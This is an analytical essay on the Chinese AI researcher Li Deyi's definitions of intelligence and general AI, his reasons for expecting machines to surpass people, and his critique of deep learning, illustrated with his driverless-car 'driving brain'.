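# Li Deyi on artificial general intelligence and whether machines will surpass humans

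## Li Deyi and his definitions of intelligence and general AI

Li Deyi (李德毅) is a Chinese computer scientist, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the country's main learned society for the field. Since 2016 he has written and spoken, to specialists and the general public, about machines that can handle many kinds of intellectual problem and about what follows if they surpass people. He expects that they will, and he thinks people's anxiety about AI has a lot to do with unease about themselves. Both opinions depend on his definition of "intelligence", which is narrower than most readers will assume.

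Li was 72 when Zhejiang Online (2016), a provincial news site, published a long interview with him. He was born in Qintong, a town in Jiangsu province, and he, his brother and a cousin are all academicians. He finished a doctorate in Britain in 1983 and returned to China to work in a field that most people then thought unpromising. Much of his research deals with uncertainty, including his "cloud model", a mathematical way of handling concepts with blurred edges, such as "warm" or "nearby". He also works on driverless cars. In 2012 his team ran a car along the motorway from Beijing to Tianjin 18 times and wrote 18 reports, counting every stop and every use of the brake. Li told the interviewer he was proud that they had managed it without the American 64-beam laser scanner. He also co-wrote *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("AI: Review and Prospects"; Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed Chinese AI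 research and discussed what the national science foundation should fund next. His co-authors included Pan Yunhe, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, three of the best-known names in Chinese AI. He gave his affiliation as the Academy of Military Sciences.

### What he has published, and for whom

- December 2016: the Zhejiang Online interview, which Hao Sisi conducted for ordinary web readers. It wanders from Go-playing computers to driverless tractors, family precepts and the fight against corruption.
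- Undated, probably between 2017 and 2022: Li, in *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten Questions on the New Generation of AI"), puts four definitions and ten open questions to fellow researchers in a one-page foreword.
- 2023: "Cognitive Physics", a paper in English for the journal *Intelligent Computing*. As Xuwen Liu, in *Machine Intelligence and Humanity Benefit From "Spiral" of Mutual Learning*, summarises it, Li concludes that people and machines gain from each other, people in wisdom and machines in intelligence.
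- January 2024: Li (2024), in *论智能的困扰和释放* ("On the Puzzle and Release of Intelligence"), offers Chinese specialists a new definition of intelligence, in a journal that CAAI runs with Harbin Engineering University.
- Spring 2024: Li, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *The Four Most Basic Elements In Machine Cognition*, set out for readers of English the theory that human and machine cognition both rest on matter, energy, structure and time. They had published a Chinese version in 2023.
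- 2024: Li (2024), in *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines*, writes in one of CAAI's English-language journals about machines that take over heavy and repetitive labour, with farm machinery as an example.
- January 2026: Li (2026), in *智创未来，未来已来*, retells the history of civilisation as three cognitive revolutions. *Science & Technology Review*, a journal for scientists of all kinds, gives the essay the English title *Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here*.
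- May 2026: Li (2026), in *Physics in the 21st Century*, a commentary for the same journal, proposes "cognitive physics" as the physics of the new century.

The definitions come from the "Ten Questions", and 2017 to 2022 is a guess at its date. The author's note calls Li honorary president of CAAI, and in December 2016 he was still president. Such notes can be out of date (one from 2024 still calls him president), but they don't list titles before people hold them. Li also took the phrase "new generation of AI" from national policy, and Tang (2020), in *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* ("On the Next Decade of AI"), dates the State Council's plan of that name to July 2017. The "Ten Questions" doesn't mention ChatGPT, with which Li and his co-authors open their spring 2024 paper, and this suggests it was written no later than 2022.

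### The four definitions

Li begins the "Ten Questions" with what he calls a basic consensus. In close paraphrase:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn, and the ability to explain and solve problems.
2. Artificial intelligence is intelligence detached from a living body, an extension of human intelligence outside it.
3. General AI can explain and solve common intellectual problems in different situations. By learning continually it builds up skills, evolves and grows.
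4. Strong intelligence is performance above the human level in one field or several. General AI "may even" have it.

Li's four sentences are better read as a proposal than as a "consensus". Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of AGI"), finds that technical writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) share neither a definition nor a measure of it. Some parts of Li's proposal are also only loosely connected.

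Li and colleagues describe learning, one half of intelligence, as the ability to explain and solve preset problems, the kind in school textbooks that someone has already formalised and solved. The other half is the same ability applied to real problems. Taken literally, this means a machine built with every textbook answer already stored would count as able to learn, even if it never learned anything new. They can't quite mean that, because they go on to describe the result of learning as a remodelled memory. This second account is better, partly because it excludes machines like the pocket calculator, which beats every human at long division but which hardly anyone would call strongly intelligent. On Li's terms, a calculator isn't intelligent at all, because nothing it does changes what it can do later.

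### Beside AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

In everyday usage, AGI means a machine that can carry out any intellectual task a person can. MBA智库, an online business encyclopedia, defines it that way in its entry *通用人工智能(Artificial General Intelligence, AGI)* and gives "strong AI" as another name. Specialists also use the names interchangeably. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), has "strong AI" (强人工智能) in its Chinese title and "artificial general intelligence" in its English one. Those colleagues include Gao Wen, who appeared with Li on the 2018 review. The Chinese word for "strong" refers to the breadth of intelligence in their paper but to its level in Li's foreword, so translating Li's "strong intelligence" as "AGI" badly misrepresents him.

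Superintelligence usually means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving AI advances too fast for people to predict or control. A common view treats AI development as a continuous progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Yang (2025) criticizes this "continuity theory" in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, arguing that the change from tool to agent is a break rather than another step in the progression.

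Li's vocabulary doesn't fit the ladder either, for a different reason. "General" refers to how many kinds of problem a machine can handle and "strong" to how well it does against people, so a machine can have a great deal of one and none of the other. Superintelligence would mean outperforming people by a wide margin in almost every field, which is far more than "one field or several". The closest his writing comes to the singularity is the claim in his January 2024 paper that intelligence can now grow faster than natural evolution, which he credits to people and machines alternately improving each other. That is a much lower bar than the singularity, since by the account in his January 2026 essay, writing and schooling met it thousands of years ago.

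How close Li's general AI is to ordinary AGI depends partly on the translation of 普遍性, the word he uses for the problems that general AI can solve. It can mean "common" or "universal", and "universal" would bring his definition near to the encyclopedia's "any intellectual task". The weaker reading, "common", looks right, because Li and colleagues write that of any machine "we expect versatility but not omnipotence". They imagine machines with different equipment, such as one with a microscope, one that can hear ultrasound, and one with a chemist's vocabulary.

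In another respect, Li requires more than the usual definition does, because he expects a machine to keep growing. A machine that could do everything a person can do but stopped learning once it left the laboratory would be AGI by the encyclopedia's standard but not by Li's. He also asks, in the ninth of his questions, how skill in one field carries over into another, so a collection of unconnected specialist programs, however large, would probably not satisfy him.

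### Must general intelligence be strong?

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In the Zhejiang Online interview, Li attributed the win to deep learning on a cluster of computers and stressed that human players had taught the program, above all Fan Hui, whom it played before it met Lee. He did not mention the enormous number of games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo is a clear example of strength without generality, because it could beat the champion at Go but could do nothing else. Li made the same distinction at the time. He said that intelligence in a particular field was easy to achieve, but that brain science had no concrete method for surpassing people across the board, in the sense of building an artificial brain.

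However, Li's definition of intelligence includes explaining problems as well as solving them, and AlphaGo can't tell anyone why a move is good. If explaining means giving reasons, AlphaGo isn't intelligent in Li's sense, let alone strongly so. Li evidently doesn't read his definition that way, since he and his co-authors cite AlphaGo as a program that surpasses the human brain at its own task. "Explain" must then include something weaker, such as assessing a position correctly.

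An imaginary assistant might draft contracts, repair code and plan kitchens, each about as well as a decent professional but never as well as a good specialist. If it keeps learning, it is general in Li's sense. Whether it is strong depends on which human it has to beat. It is strong at nothing if it has to beat the best human in each field, as AlphaGo famously did in Go. But Li and colleagues also use a lower standard when they write that machines could well surpass ordinary white-collar workers at secretarial work. If the assistant only has to beat an ordinary person, it is strong in almost every field, because an ordinary person can't draft a contract or repair code at all.

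Li leaves open, as the second of the ten questions, whether general intelligence must be strong and how the two relate. His own "may even" already implies that it need not be. That holds if strength is measured against champions, but a general AI of professional standard is almost automatically strong when compared with ordinary people. The requirement of continued growth also suggests that general AI will be strong, since a machine that never stops learning will probably overtake the specialists in some field, though that is a forecast about machines and doesn't follow from the definition. Li never fixes the standard of comparison, which matters every time he writes that machines will surpass people, because AlphaGo, the assistant and a superintelligence would each make the claim true in a different sense. The first sense had come true by 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the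 world champion Garry Kasparov, whose defeats Li brings up in the 2016 interview.

### Intelligence without consciousness or desire

In the 2016 interview, Li described AI "in plain terms" as a simulation of the information processes of human consciousness and thinking. This is a stock formula for lay readers and shouldn't be given much weight, but it includes consciousness, which the definition in the "Ten Questions" omits. By January 2024 he was offering a definition, 33 characters long in Chinese, that covers both people and machines and is meant to separate intelligence from consciousness, desire and emotion. In his May 2026 commentary, Li calls consciousness a "black box" and says that taking intelligence out of it makes intelligence transparent and open to physical explanation.

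Li argues for the separation by first dividing the inner world into five parts: consciousness, desire, emotion, belief and intelligence. He holds that people have different values because they combine these parts differently. If intelligence is one of five parts, one can at least imagine it without the others. In the January 2026 essay, he compares the mechanisation of mathematics with writing. Writing on bamboo, silk and paper let thoughts leave the body and outlive the thinker, and he says the mechanisation of mathematics began to let intelligence leave the body too. Li and colleagues also cite Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that a machine's failure in a beauty contest should not count against it. They take this to apply to thinking machines that lack consciousness and emotion.

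The comparison with writing is the weak part of Li's argument. A book records the results of someone's thinking but can't solve a problem its author never met. Computers are much better evidence, because they solve new problems and few people think AlphaGo wanted to win. So some of what Li calls intelligence exists separately from the rest of the mind. It is harder to say whether all of it does, and his own account of how the brain evolved gives some reason for caution, because he places consciousness in the brainstem and says that emotion arrived with the mammals and that the cortex grew on top of both.

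Other Chinese researchers include consciousness in their accounts of AGI. Liu and colleagues trace the dangers of AGI partly to an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. A reader who applies their sense of the term to Li's work will see predictions about conscious machines that he does not make. Liu and colleagues also list models that nobody can explain as a source of danger. This complicates Li's hope of transparency, because removing consciousness from the definition of intelligence does not make neural networks any easier to interpret.

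Li was less sure of the boundary when he wrote the "Ten Questions". In the first question, he asked whether consciousness, emotion, wisdom and intelligence contain one another or are merely associated, including whether intelligence contains consciousness and emotion or consciousness contains intelligence. If intelligence contains consciousness and emotion, his later definition is wrong, and no machine could have intelligence without them. The five-part list amounts to an answer because it places the parts side by side, but he reached it by defining the words, not by discovering anything about minds. The list omits wisdom, which he left undefined in the foreword. In January 2024, he attributed wisdom to people and intelligence to machines.

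The fourth question is whether a robot without feelings would have any drive to learn. It concerns the first clause of Li's definition, since learning is half of what he means by intelligence. The fifth is where human preferences and choices of attention come from, and how a new generation of AI could have them. A machine that learns from the world has to attend to some things and ignore others. Li can keep desire out of the machine if people make that choice for it, but if the machine has to choose for itself, he needs to explain how its preferences differ from desires.

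## Why he expects machines to surpass human intelligence

Whether or not a machine could ever want anything, Li expects machines to outdo people at learning and at explaining and solving problems. In his January 2026 essay he writes that people already accept that machines are physically stronger than they are, and that a machine lead in intelligence will also become normal in the end. He gives his reasons piecemeal, over ten years of papers and interviews. Put together, they run like this:

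1. Cognition, in a person or a machine, comes down to learning and to explaining and solving problems.
2. Human and machine cognition rest on the same four elements: matter, energy, structure and time.
3. People and machines both hold off disorder by drawing on energy from outside.
4. Machine intelligence therefore doesn't differ in kind from human intelligence.
5. Machines think faster than people, don't tire, and can copy what they have learned to other machines.
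6. So machines will surpass people, and people will come to find this ordinary.

Li's forecast depends much less on the physics than he suggests. A crane lifts more than any person although a motor works nothing like a muscle, and a machine could likewise beat people at solving problems by a wholly different process. Its advantages would be speed, stamina and copying. Li needs the physics for a different argument. He complains that since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name, people have tended to insist that machines aren't "really" intelligent. That objection fails if human and machine thought are the same kind of thing.

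### The four elements

Li and colleagues derive their four elements from history. A Stone Age tool such as a wheel has matter and structure, since it is wood in a particular shape. The steam engine adds energy. A "cognitive machine", Li's name for a machine that can perceive, remember, learn, think and act, adds time. Its clock signal fixes the order of operations, so there is always a next moment at which the machine can continue from where it was. They don't count a pendulum clock, because it shows the time but time contributes nothing to its running.

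In a 2024 paper on the foundations of cognitive physics, Li derives information from structure and time rather than treating it as a fifth element. He combines the four elements into two kinds of construct. A hard construct is a physical object with structure, such as a wheel, a chip or a brain. A soft construct is a content of thought, such as a concept or a program, and it needs a physical carrier. In a driverless car, the chassis, sensors and chips are hard, while the driving program, the map and the traffic rules are soft. Li's example in *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines* is sheet music, a soft construct that a violin, a piano or a drum can each turn into sound. He uses the distinction to suggest that a thought might move from a brain to a chip, as a tune can move from a violin to a piano.

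None of this shows that a given machine is organised to think. A washing machine with an electronic timer has all four elements: matter, energy, structure, and a clock that puts filling, washing and spinning in the right order. Like the pocket calculator, it learns nothing, so Li wouldn't call it intelligent. Learning is what sets a thinking machine apart, and we can't tell which machines can learn by checking for the four elements. Li could give a better answer by using his own view that structure determines function, since a log and a wheel are the same wood with different structures. *Intelligence is Physical* (Chen, Cambria and colleagues, 2025) also grounds intelligence in physics, but traces it to interactions across nested levels of complexity, from basic physical structures up through life and nervous systems to adaptive behaviour. On a view like this, a list of elements explains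 very little without an account of how they fit together.

Li also changes his account of which machines have time. In 2024 he said the machines of the industrial age lacked it. In the January 2026 essay he lists the steam engine and the clock among the inventions that embedded structure in matter, energy and time. If a steam engine has all four elements, time no longer distinguishes machines that think from other machines.

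Machines' behavior is better evidence that their intelligence is like ours than the four-element theory is. Chatbots now hold conversations that people can't tell from human ones. Li also relies on this evidence, which would be just as strong if the theory were false.

### From a clock to negative entropy

In physics, entropy measures disorder, and the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. In *What Is Life?*, Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, argued that organisms put off decay by feeding on "negative entropy", meaning that they maintain their own order by making their surroundings more disordered. Li extends this idea to machines. In his account, energy drives a clock, the clock provides a timing sequence, and the sequence supports recursion, in which a procedure calls itself to handle smaller versions of the same problem. Recursion then maintains the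 machine's negative entropy. In his May 2026 commentary, Li calls the clock, the timing sequence and recursion the keys to activating the machine.

This accurately describes an ordinary digital computer as far as recursion, but the last link does not follow. Li treats a timing sequence as if it were the same as order, in the sense opposite to disorder. The Chinese words for both contain the character 序, but they mean different things. A computer that fills its memory with random numbers carries out every instruction in sequence and ends up with a memory full of noise.

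Li and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. They write that a machine can fall into an endless cycle that achieves nothing while still consuming energy, and they compare this to the delusions of a mental patient. Such a machine has energy, a clock, sequence and repetition, but makes no progress. A supply of energy and order is therefore at most necessary for thinking, and machines that don't think, such as refrigerators, also have one.

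Liu reports that Li thinks machines can count as living things because, like humans, they reduce the disorder in their environment. This is backwards, since people and computers both add disorder to their surroundings, mostly as heat, to keep themselves in working order. Li and colleagues later wrote that a cognitive machine is not a living entity made of cells and can't reproduce. Li's forecast doesn't depend on whether machines are alive, because a machine doesn't have to be alive to surpass human intelligence.

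### How fast is a thought?

Li calls the machine's advantage "brute-force thinking" ("intense thinking" in some of his English texts), by which he means thought that wins by speed, exhaustive search and unlimited copying. By his estimate, a human thinking cycle takes between a millisecond and a large part of a second, while a machine's can be as short as a picosecond, a millionth of a millionth of a second. If machines got down to a femtosecond, a thousand times shorter still, their cycle would be to one second as one second is to 32 million years. A human life lasts about 3 billion seconds, and he concludes that a machine needs only a few seconds to replay all the thinking in a hundred-year life.

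The ratio is right, and 3 billion seconds is about 95 years. The replay time depends on what counts as a thought. At one thought per second a life contains 3 billion of them, and a machine that has one thought per picosecond gets through them in

3 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² seconds = 0.003 seconds.

That is a thousand times quicker than Li says. His "few seconds" follows if people have a thousand thoughts a second, the fast end of his range. Real processors are slower than he assumes. They run at about 4 or 5 billion cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 200 picoseconds or more. If a person has one thought a second, these processors would get through a lifetime of thoughts in a bit less than a second.

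All of this assumes that one clock tick is one thought, which is wrong for both machines and people. Li and colleagues note that large language models have up to hundreds of billions of connection parameters. A model that uses 200 billion of them for each word has to do roughly 200 billion multiplications per word. If it did them one after another, at a picosecond each, each word would take a fifth of a second, so the model would produce five words a second, perhaps twice as fast as a person talks.

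The brain does its work in parallel. Li's own essay gives it nearly 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes some 100 trillion connections. Suppose, crudely, that each connection passes one signal a second and that a machine needs one operation to imitate each signal. The replay then looks very different:

| What a life's thinking consists of | Total | Time at one operation per picosecond |
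|---|---|---|
| One thought per second | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 milliseconds |
| A thousand thoughts per second | 3 × 10¹² | 3 seconds |
| One signal per connection per second | 3 × 10²³ | about 9,500 years |

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, in *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large Models and Their Development Trends"), says the human brain has 86 billion neurons with several thousand synapses each, which would make the 9,500 years several times longer.

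Machines also work in parallel. A leading AI chip does on the order of 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, which cuts the 9,500 years to nine or ten. A hundred thousand such chips would need less than an hour if the work divided perfectly among them. Li's conclusion that machines are enormously faster therefore still holds, but the lead comes mostly from buying more chips and electricity rather than from clock speed. The Tsinghua institute puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, so a hundred thousand chips, at about a kilowatt each, use as much power as 5 million brains. The time estimates depend on my assumption of one signal per second, and no calculation of this kind measures the quality of thought.

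### The digits of pi

Li's favourite illustration of brute force is the calculation of π. He says that people with simple tools took 1,700 years to gain one decimal place and another 800 to gain four more, and that computers then reached a trillion places in 70 years.

Li's ancient figures for π are mostly correct. The Babylonians used 25/8, or 3.125. Archimedes used polygons of 96 sides to show that π lies between 3.140845 and 3.142857, and around AD 480 the Chinese mathematician Zu Chongzhi narrowed the range to between 3.1415926 and 3.1415927. Li's counting is less accurate. Zu's limits fix seven decimal places, five more than Archimedes's. In *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines*, Li says that the step from Archimedes to Zu took 2,400 years, but his own dates for them, 200 BC and AD 500, are only 700 years apart, and the 2,400 years are counted from the Babylonians.

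Most of Li's errors about computers understate their progress, which weakens his own case. ENIAC, an early computer, calculated 2,037 digits of pi in 1949, a year earlier than Li says. Alexander Yee and Shigeru Kondo reached 5 trillion digits in 2010, which Li gives as 5 billion, and 10 trillion in 2011, which he gives as one trillion. Yasumasa Kanada's team in Tokyo had already passed a trillion in 2002. By 2025 the record was 300 trillion.

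More importantly, Li leaves out the more than 1,400 years between Zu and ENIAC, when people without computers calculated π to many more decimal places than Zu had. Jamshid al-Kashi reached 16 places in 1424, John Machin reached 100 in 1706, and William Shanks reached 527 correct places in 1873. Machin and Shanks had replaced polygons with infinite series, sums that approach π much faster as terms are added. ENIAC used Machin's formula, and Yee and Kondo used one that David and Gregory Chudnovsky had published in the 1980s. Li is therefore comparing ancient methods worked by hand with modern methods worked by machine, and crediting the machine with the mathematics developed in between.

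### Problems without a known method

Speed helps with π because someone has already specified the task, with a known procedure and one right answer, so perhaps machines will surpass people only at tasks of that sort. Li comes close to granting this objection when he describes how to give a machine the ability to think. He says people should first formalise its working language, then mechanise it, and then automate it. With automation, he says, machines "can surpass mankind in the profundity of thought". Formalising the language may well be the hard part.

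A mathematical result from 2026 refutes one version of the objection, that machines only run known procedures faster. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture had been open since 2002, and nobody had a procedure for proving it that a machine could simply run faster. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

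This supports Li's forecast better than it supports his explanation. A proof of 100 steps with ten possible moves at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths. A machine that tried one every femtosecond would need 10⁸⁵ seconds, and only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. A machine that finds such a proof must have learned which few moves are worth trying, so "brute force" is a poor description of its method.

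A narrower objection still holds. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a program can check whether a proposed proof is correct. Aaronson reports that OpenAI released this proof with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. There is no such checker for how to settle a strike or bring up a difficult child, and a machine that thinks a million times faster may just reach a bad answer sooner. Some work also has to wait for physical processes. Faster chips won't make wheat ripen before the summer, even on a farm with the driverless tractors Li is fond of.

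### Copying

I think Li's strongest argument is that machine intelligence can be copied, while human intelligence can't. He had already made it in a 2016 interview with Zhejiang Online. Even the child of a master of English has to memorise the vocabulary from scratch, he said, but once one machine recognises speech with 97% accuracy, every machine in the world can in principle do the same.

His other example came from his own driverless cars. A Beijing taxi driver who knows the city by heart would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well. Li could swap the driving memory in one of his cars and have it able to navigate Tianjin in perhaps two days. The same car could also hold driving memory for Beijing, Chongqing, Chicago and New York.

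Comparing two years with two days isn't quite fair, because someone still has to make the Tianjin memory before anyone can swap it in. Copying also spreads mistakes. A million copies of that speech recogniser all get 3% wrong, and quite possibly the same 3%. Copying isn't free either, although Li claimed in 2016 that it was. Li and colleagues point out that a machine's hard constructs can't grow, repair or replicate themselves, so every extra copy running needs another chip and more power.

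Still, a machine has to become better than a great surgeon only once, because its skill can then be copied to other machines. When the surgeon retires, most of her skill goes with her, and her students spend years recovering part of it. Li calls education humanity's greatest piece of wisdom because it packs thousands of years of learning into a few years of school, but it is slow and loses a lot.

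### From "no concrete method" to "the norm"

In 2016 Li said that brain science had no concrete method for surpassing people in every field, and that even in particular fields people still had to do some of the formalising. By spring 2024 he and his colleagues were reserving for people mainly the jobs that require high emotional intelligence, and in January 2026 he wrote that machine superiority would become the norm.

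Li's apparent reversal is partly a change in the question. In 2016 he tied overall superiority to making an artificial brain or organs from DNA or by some other biological route. A decade later he thought he had found a common basis for human and machine cognition, so silicon would be enough, and chatbots had made the Turing test an everyday event. It is also consistent to believe that nobody knows the method today and that someone will eventually find it. The 2026 sentence also omits the words "across the board". Li has become more confident, but his standard of comparison is no more definite than before.

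He also hasn't said when machines will surpass humans. In 2016 he expected the next 15 to 20 years, until between 2031 and 2036, to be the age of AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean he expected AI to surpass humans by then. He comes closest to giving a deadline in the paper with his colleagues, where they predict that the "embodied Turing test" will become routine in perhaps no more than 100 years. A machine passes that test when observers can't tell its physical work from that of a machine under skilled human control, so the prediction is about matching humans rather than surpassing them. The Tsinghua institute was bolder and predicted general AI within ten or perhaps twenty years.

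Li mentions neither superintelligence nor the singularity in the 2016 interview, the "Ten Questions", his two English papers of 2024 or the January 2026 essay. A chart in the essay shows machine intelligence growing exponentially, over years or less, while education works over decades. But a singularity would also require machines that improve themselves. Li has raised that possibility only as a question, asking in the ninth of the "Ten Questions" whether a new generation of AI could learn to program its own software.

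## What he says today's machines still lack

A machine that could rewrite its own software would be growing by itself, which is what Li expects of general AI. When he submitted *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines* in June 2023, he thought deep learning could not yet produce such a machine. Deep learning trains a many-layered network by adjusting the strengths of its connections until its outputs fit the data. Li listed seven things wrong with it:

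| Li's complaint in 2023 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training data come out of sequence and from other people's viewpoints, not the machine's own | Partly overcome, and never quite true of driving |
| Training seldom combines vision, language and bodily action | Largely overcome |
| People have to label the data, which is expensive | Already doubtful in 2023 |
| Networks have no selective attention | Already doubtful in 2023, at least as he worded it |
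| Networks generalise poorly, pick up biases and are easy to fool | Remains |
| Large networks take enormous computation to train | Remains |
| A network can't learn while in use | Remains, though stored notes get round part of it |

Li blames all seven on deep learning's poor explainability, but that can't be right for most of them. Labeling data, for example, would cost just as much for a transparent network as for an opaque one.

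### Labels, attention and the senses

A label is the answer that a person attaches to a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Li quotes a saying that you get as much intelligence as you put in labour. But ChatGPT, which he discusses at the start of the same paper, learned mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, where the answer is already in the text. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 method that learns from images without labels. Labelling hasn't disappeared, though. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes AD-Memo, a driving system that writes notes about what it sees. No public driving dataset contained such notes, so its developers built two that did.

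The complaint about attention is odder, because ChatGPT is a transformer, a type of network whose central mechanism, called attention, calculates how much each word should count in interpreting the others. *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) had already proposed a driving network modelled on human perception, memory and attention. Li may have meant something narrower, because he adds that networks can't interpret new observations in light of the current job and long-term memories. That was a fair criticism of most chatbots in June 2023. By September, *DiLu* (2023) described a language-model driver that did something similar. The system turned a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, used it to find similar past scenes, and gave the model the reasoning that had worked in them.

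Li's claim about the senses was better supported. ChatGPT relied entirely on words when he wrote, but OpenAI added images and voice that September, before his paper came out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *自动驾驶发展现状及趋势* ("Current Status and Development Trends of Autonomous Driving"), describe autonomous driving as moving towards models that combine vision, language and action, as Li wanted.

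Li's argument that words aren't enough is weaker than his conclusion. He cites the psychologist Albert Mehrabian's rule that words carry 7% of the information in human interaction, tone of voice 38%, and facial expression and body language 55%. But Mehrabian was studying how people judge a speaker's feelings when the words, voice and face conflict, so the percentages don't apply to factual information such as train times.

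Driving systems commonly learn from the car's own viewpoint, using frames from its cameras in order. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) gives its model six camera views and a running memory of the scene. A model trained on recordings still doesn't choose where to go and look, because someone else was driving when they were made. But Li's own method of teaching a car also begins with an expert driving.

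### Unfamiliar roads and lasting lessons

Robustness is still a problem. In *Embodied Cognition Augmented End2End Autonomous Driving*, Niu, Zheng and colleagues study end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns sensor data into a driving plan. They find that such models have limited capacity on data unlike their training data, whereas a human driver can drive safely even in unseen situations. *Physical AI*, a review of AI that works in the physical world, adds that language models still have great difficulty respecting basic physical laws and interacting with their surroundings. It also lists limited computing resources among the field's obstacles. A shortage of computing resources is different from an inability, however, and the ease of copying that Li stresses makes it less serious.

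For Li, the most important ability that machines still lack is learning while in use, since he counts continued growth as part of general AI. He gives the example of a machine that has to recognise a new kind of object, which it can't do until engineers amend the model and retrain it. This example is now dated, because a user can show a chatbot a picture of an unfamiliar tool and it can recognise the tool for the rest of the conversation.

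Making the lesson last is harder. *DiLu* saves new experiences after it reasons correctly or works out what it should have done, but its underlying language model stays the same. The 2026 system in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* can read its long-term memory but not add to it while reasoning about a scene.

Whether saved notes count as learning depends on which of Li's accounts of memory is used. At the end of the paper, he says that learning makes tiny adjustments to a machine's long-term memory, which he equates with the connections of its network. *DiLu* doesn't adjust those connections, so by this account it doesn't learn. But in Li's own car, long-term memory consists of maps and traffic rules on memory sticks, and by that standard *DiLu* learns every time it saves a scene.

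SenseRobot, a robot with a mechanical arm, has beaten grandmasters at Chinese chess. Li asks whether it would grow if someone put it in a chess institute to learn from strong players. A library of old games might help it a little, but it would be much more impressive if it began to play better in positions unlike any it had stored.

### Is the Turing machine to blame?

Li thinks today's machines are limited by deep learning and, more fundamentally, by the Turing machine. Alan Turing described this imaginary device in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. Li objects that it leaves out interaction with the world and emphasizes computation at the expense of memory. In his January 2026 essay, he was still calling on researchers to go beyond it.

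The complaint about interaction applies to the textbook model, in which the whole problem is on the tape at the start and the machine stops when it has the answer. Driving doesn't fit that model, because a driver never gets the whole problem in advance. But real computers accept new input as they run. A car's computer can do a new calculation many times a second and keep the results of each for the next.

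Li's complaint about memory concerns how machines use it, since a Turing machine's tape is already an unlimited memory. He wants machines to use memory to select the calculations worth doing. A driver at a familiar roundabout, for example, considers only the two or three paths that experience leaves, not every path a car could physically take. In the words of Li and colleagues, memory is "before computation and restricts computation".

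Li had a better target in a 2015 article on formalising brain cognition, where he criticised the von Neumann computer, the standard design, for separating computing, storage and interaction. He said that combining them as the brain does could save a great deal of energy. The separation is a real engineering problem, because moving data between memory and processor takes time and power. But a chip that solved it still couldn't calculate anything a Turing machine can't. Li and his colleagues now propose combining existing processors with future chips that compute inside memory. "Going beyond the Turing machine" is therefore a call for different engineering.

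The 2015 article also suggests that the brain may have only one algorithm, which compares what it perceives with what it remembers. *DiLu*'s search for similar scenes resembles this comparison, and an experiment in *XMind* (2026) gives the idea some support. A language-model driver that saw only the current frame succeeded in 50% of runs, and adding a short working memory raised this to 66.7%. With past experience that matched the scene, the driver succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 83.3% with experience from other kinds of scene.

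More memory isn't always better, though. Across 15 random starting points, three frames of working memory led to 12 successes (80%), and one frame led to 11 (73.3%). Five frames did no better than three. The developers of AD-Memo argue that driving needs less memory than many tasks, because a car has to steer safely whether or not it passed a junction a minute ago.

### One decision in the driving brain

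Li's remedy begins with a loop of perception, cognition and action, and he has spent more than a decade building one into his "driving brain", the system that controls his driverless cars. Suppose one of these cars comes up behind a slow lorry. In the design that Li describes, the decision to overtake goes like this:

1. Satellite positioning locates the car to within centimetres. Other sensors measure its speed and acceleration, cameras take pictures, and radar measures the distance and direction of the lorry. A short-term memory holds these readings.
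2. The system fuses the readings into a "driving situation map" and sends it to working memory. The 2015 article specifies that this map takes the driver's viewpoint.
3. Selective attention retrieves what matters from long-term memory, such as the lane layout and the rules on overtaking and right of way.
4. Working memory acts as a blackboard, where the system puts the present situation beside the retrieved knowledge and decides to overtake.
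5. The control system turns the decision into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.
6. Motion sensors report what the car actually did, and the controller corrects any error. Other sensors record how the surroundings have changed, and the loop begins again.

In step 3, memory limits what the car has to calculate in step 4. For example, if the rules forbid overtaking here, the car doesn't need to work out how to overtake.

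Li says his design is as effective as one that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, but he reports no test comparing them. The clearest advantage of Li's design is that an engineer can inspect its steps. If the car pulls out when it shouldn't, the engineer may be able to tell from the blackboard whether it missed an oncoming van or misapplied a rule. An end-to-end network has no such obvious place to look. Li and his colleagues think end-to-end learning has had too much influence on the field, but the field has kept moving towards it. Yet the newer systems again include something like Li's separate memories. The long-term memory in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* holds driving common sense, traffic rules and lessons from successful drives.

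### A core to start from

Turing suggested in 1950 that people might write a "child program" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. Li's version is the "baby cognitive nucleus", a starting core in hardware that stands in for what a baby inherits. Li and colleagues teach the driving brain in three stages. First, an expert drives while the machine learns. Next, the machine drives and the expert steps in if necessary. Finally, the machine drives and learns alone, moving what it has learned into long-term memory. If it does badly, it goes back a stage. Li complains that the car industry's scale, from L0 (no automation) to L5 (full automation), has drawn attention away from whether a car can learn.

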